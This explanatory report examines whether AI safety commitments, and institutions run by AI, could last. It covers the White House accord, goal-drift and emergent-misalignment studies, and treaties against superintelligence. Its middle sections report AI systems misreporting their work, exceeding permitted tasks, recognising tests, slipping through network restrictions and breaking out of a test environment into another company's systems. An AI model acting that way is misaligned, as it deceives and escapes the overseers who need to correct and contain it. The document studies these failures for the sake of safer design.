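The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor is to make its own assessment, and a board committee is to oversee the arrangement.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no law, no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. A company that stopped complying would break a public promise but not a statute. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that such promises can still shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

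Binding rules may replace the accord. Its signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build new models. But Trump remains president, and the scope and timing of any law are uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

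Redefining a term can also change what a law covers. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and told an adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days. Arnold & Porter note that only Congress can change the statutory definition, but that doing so could change which technologies existing laws cover.

### Why three years say little about centuries

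The four commitments have existed for a combined 5.8 years, and three of them have changed for the worse. That is about one change for every two years a commitment has existed, compared with one ending every 85 years for the arms-control agreements. Because there are so few cases, the 95% range for the true rate is wide, from one change every eight months to one every nine years.

Even at the lowest rate in that range, a commitment would have only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of lasting a century unchanged. But this extrapolation means very little, because the oldest commitment in the record is three years old. Constitutions become less likely to end once they survive their first decades, and AI rules might become more durable with age too. A treaty or a statute should be harder to undo than an executive order, which any new president can revoke, or a company policy, which the company can rewrite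 by itself.

The sample is also biased towards failure, since these commitments are well known partly because they changed. The changes were not independent, because AI companies and governments were all responding to the same commercial race, and the same president revoked Biden's order and signed the accord.

Even if none of the four had changed, they would have existed for a total of only 8.8 years by 1 December 2026, and the 3/N rule would still have allowed a rate of about one change every three years. The record shows that competition and elections can quickly undo AI commitments that are easy to reverse, but it can't show how long a well-enforced law would last.

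### Keeping to a goal over a long task

The AI systems that might enforce such laws would have to follow their instructions for much longer than anyone has tested. Researchers have begun by studying *goal drift*, the tendency of an AI agent (a model that takes actions to carry out tasks) to move away from its assigned goal over time.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated environment and then exposed them to competing goals. In some runs, the agents first had to pursue a different goal as a means to the main one. The researchers measured how far each agent's behaviour moved from a neutral baseline. All the agents drifted to some extent, and they drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure. The best agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the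 hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words.

Later models are better at keeping to their goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents told to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, and recent models held to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, these models often drifted too instead of returning to it.

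This second result is a problem for an institution that passes work from one AI system to another. Finnveden and colleagues propose frequently resetting systems to a tested state. A reset system would still need records of its predecessor's work, and those records could cause it to go wrong again. The institution would have to check the records as well as the system.

Both experiments are short simulations with a simple goal, so they are weak evidence about how agents would apply a constitution. They are more useful for finding ways drift can start.

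### Changes during further training

Further training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, in ways its developers didn't intend. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code. Researchers at OpenAI later found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse a similar effect, so developers who notice such a change may be able to repair it with little extra training.

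OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to one of its main products, GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the new model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking first.

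The new model was also more capable. It was less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope. An AI system guarding a dangerous technology would need to do both, since rivals would put obstacles in its way and its founders would want firm limits on its power.

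OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. However, the new model was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

The episode is somewhat encouraging, because OpenAI's tests found the problem and the company cancelled a planned release. But the check depended on OpenAI's willingness to act on the results while it was competing with Anthropic. OpenAI had also paused training its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had resumed training by mid-November, after cutting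 off the models' internet access.

Failures can also involve many agents at once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The incident shows why a vote among many AI systems may offer much less protection than a calculation that assumes independent errors would suggest. Because the agents had been exchanging messages, it doesn't show what the same number would have done separately.

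### What would have to improve

Before an institution could rely on AI systems for centuries, its designers would need evidence that the systems report their own work accurately and stay within their limits as they become more capable. The designers would also need tests that remain informative when a system can detect that it is being tested, and a way to stop a faulty system from misleading its successors.

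How low the failure rate would need to be depends on how much harm one failure could do. Suppose engineers test a system on 1,000 independent tasks and find no breach of its limits. By the 3/N rule, it could still breach them in up to 0.3% of tasks. An institution that ran a million tasks a day could have up to 3,000 breaches daily. Most might be trivial or easy to reverse, as many errors by human officials are, but the institution would need to catch the dangerous ones before they caused lasting harm.

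Present failures do not settle whether engineers can achieve this. Companies built today's systems quickly and mainly to be useful to customers, while Finnveden and colleagues assume builders who have plenty of time and put stability first. Such builders could also keep using one well-tested model. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved differently from GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI had developed the model further, and a stored copy of GPT-6 Astra would not have changed. The drift experiments suggest real progress within about a year. But GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a more capable model can be worse at keeping to its limits, so designers can't count on the problem disappearing as AI improves.

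### Two proposed treaties

Some researchers want governments to agree not to build the most powerful systems until these problems are solved. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human abilities across nearly all intellectual work. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train models, restrict some research and track AI chips.

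The draft treaty has no expiry date and is meant to hold back superintelligence until people can develop it without catastrophic risk, which could take a few years or much longer. A member could leave after giving twelve months' notice, compared with six for the ABM treaty and three for the NPT. During that year it would have to help inspectors ensure that it could not build the banned systems after leaving. This addresses a weakness of earlier treaties. But a government that left in order to build superintelligence would have a strong reason not to cooperate, and the other members would then have to stop it themselves.

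*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) proposes national laws and international institutions that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. This is a target for how long the measures should work, not a term after which members would vote on renewal. In the meantime, governments would build international oversight strong enough to survive rivalry between states.

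*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan, so negotiators would still have to write the treaty's exit clause. If they left one out, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would generally bar members from withdrawing, unless the parties had intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. A member with that right would have to give at least twelve months' notice.

If these treaties ended at the same rate as the seventeen arms-control agreements, each would have about a 79% chance of lasting 20 years and a 31% chance of lasting a century. A ban on superintelligence would more closely resemble the agreements that limited rivals' main forces, which typically lasted about 15 years. If the ban had a median life of 15 years and the same risk of ending every year, it would have about a 40% chance of lasting 20 years and about a 1% chance of lasting a century.
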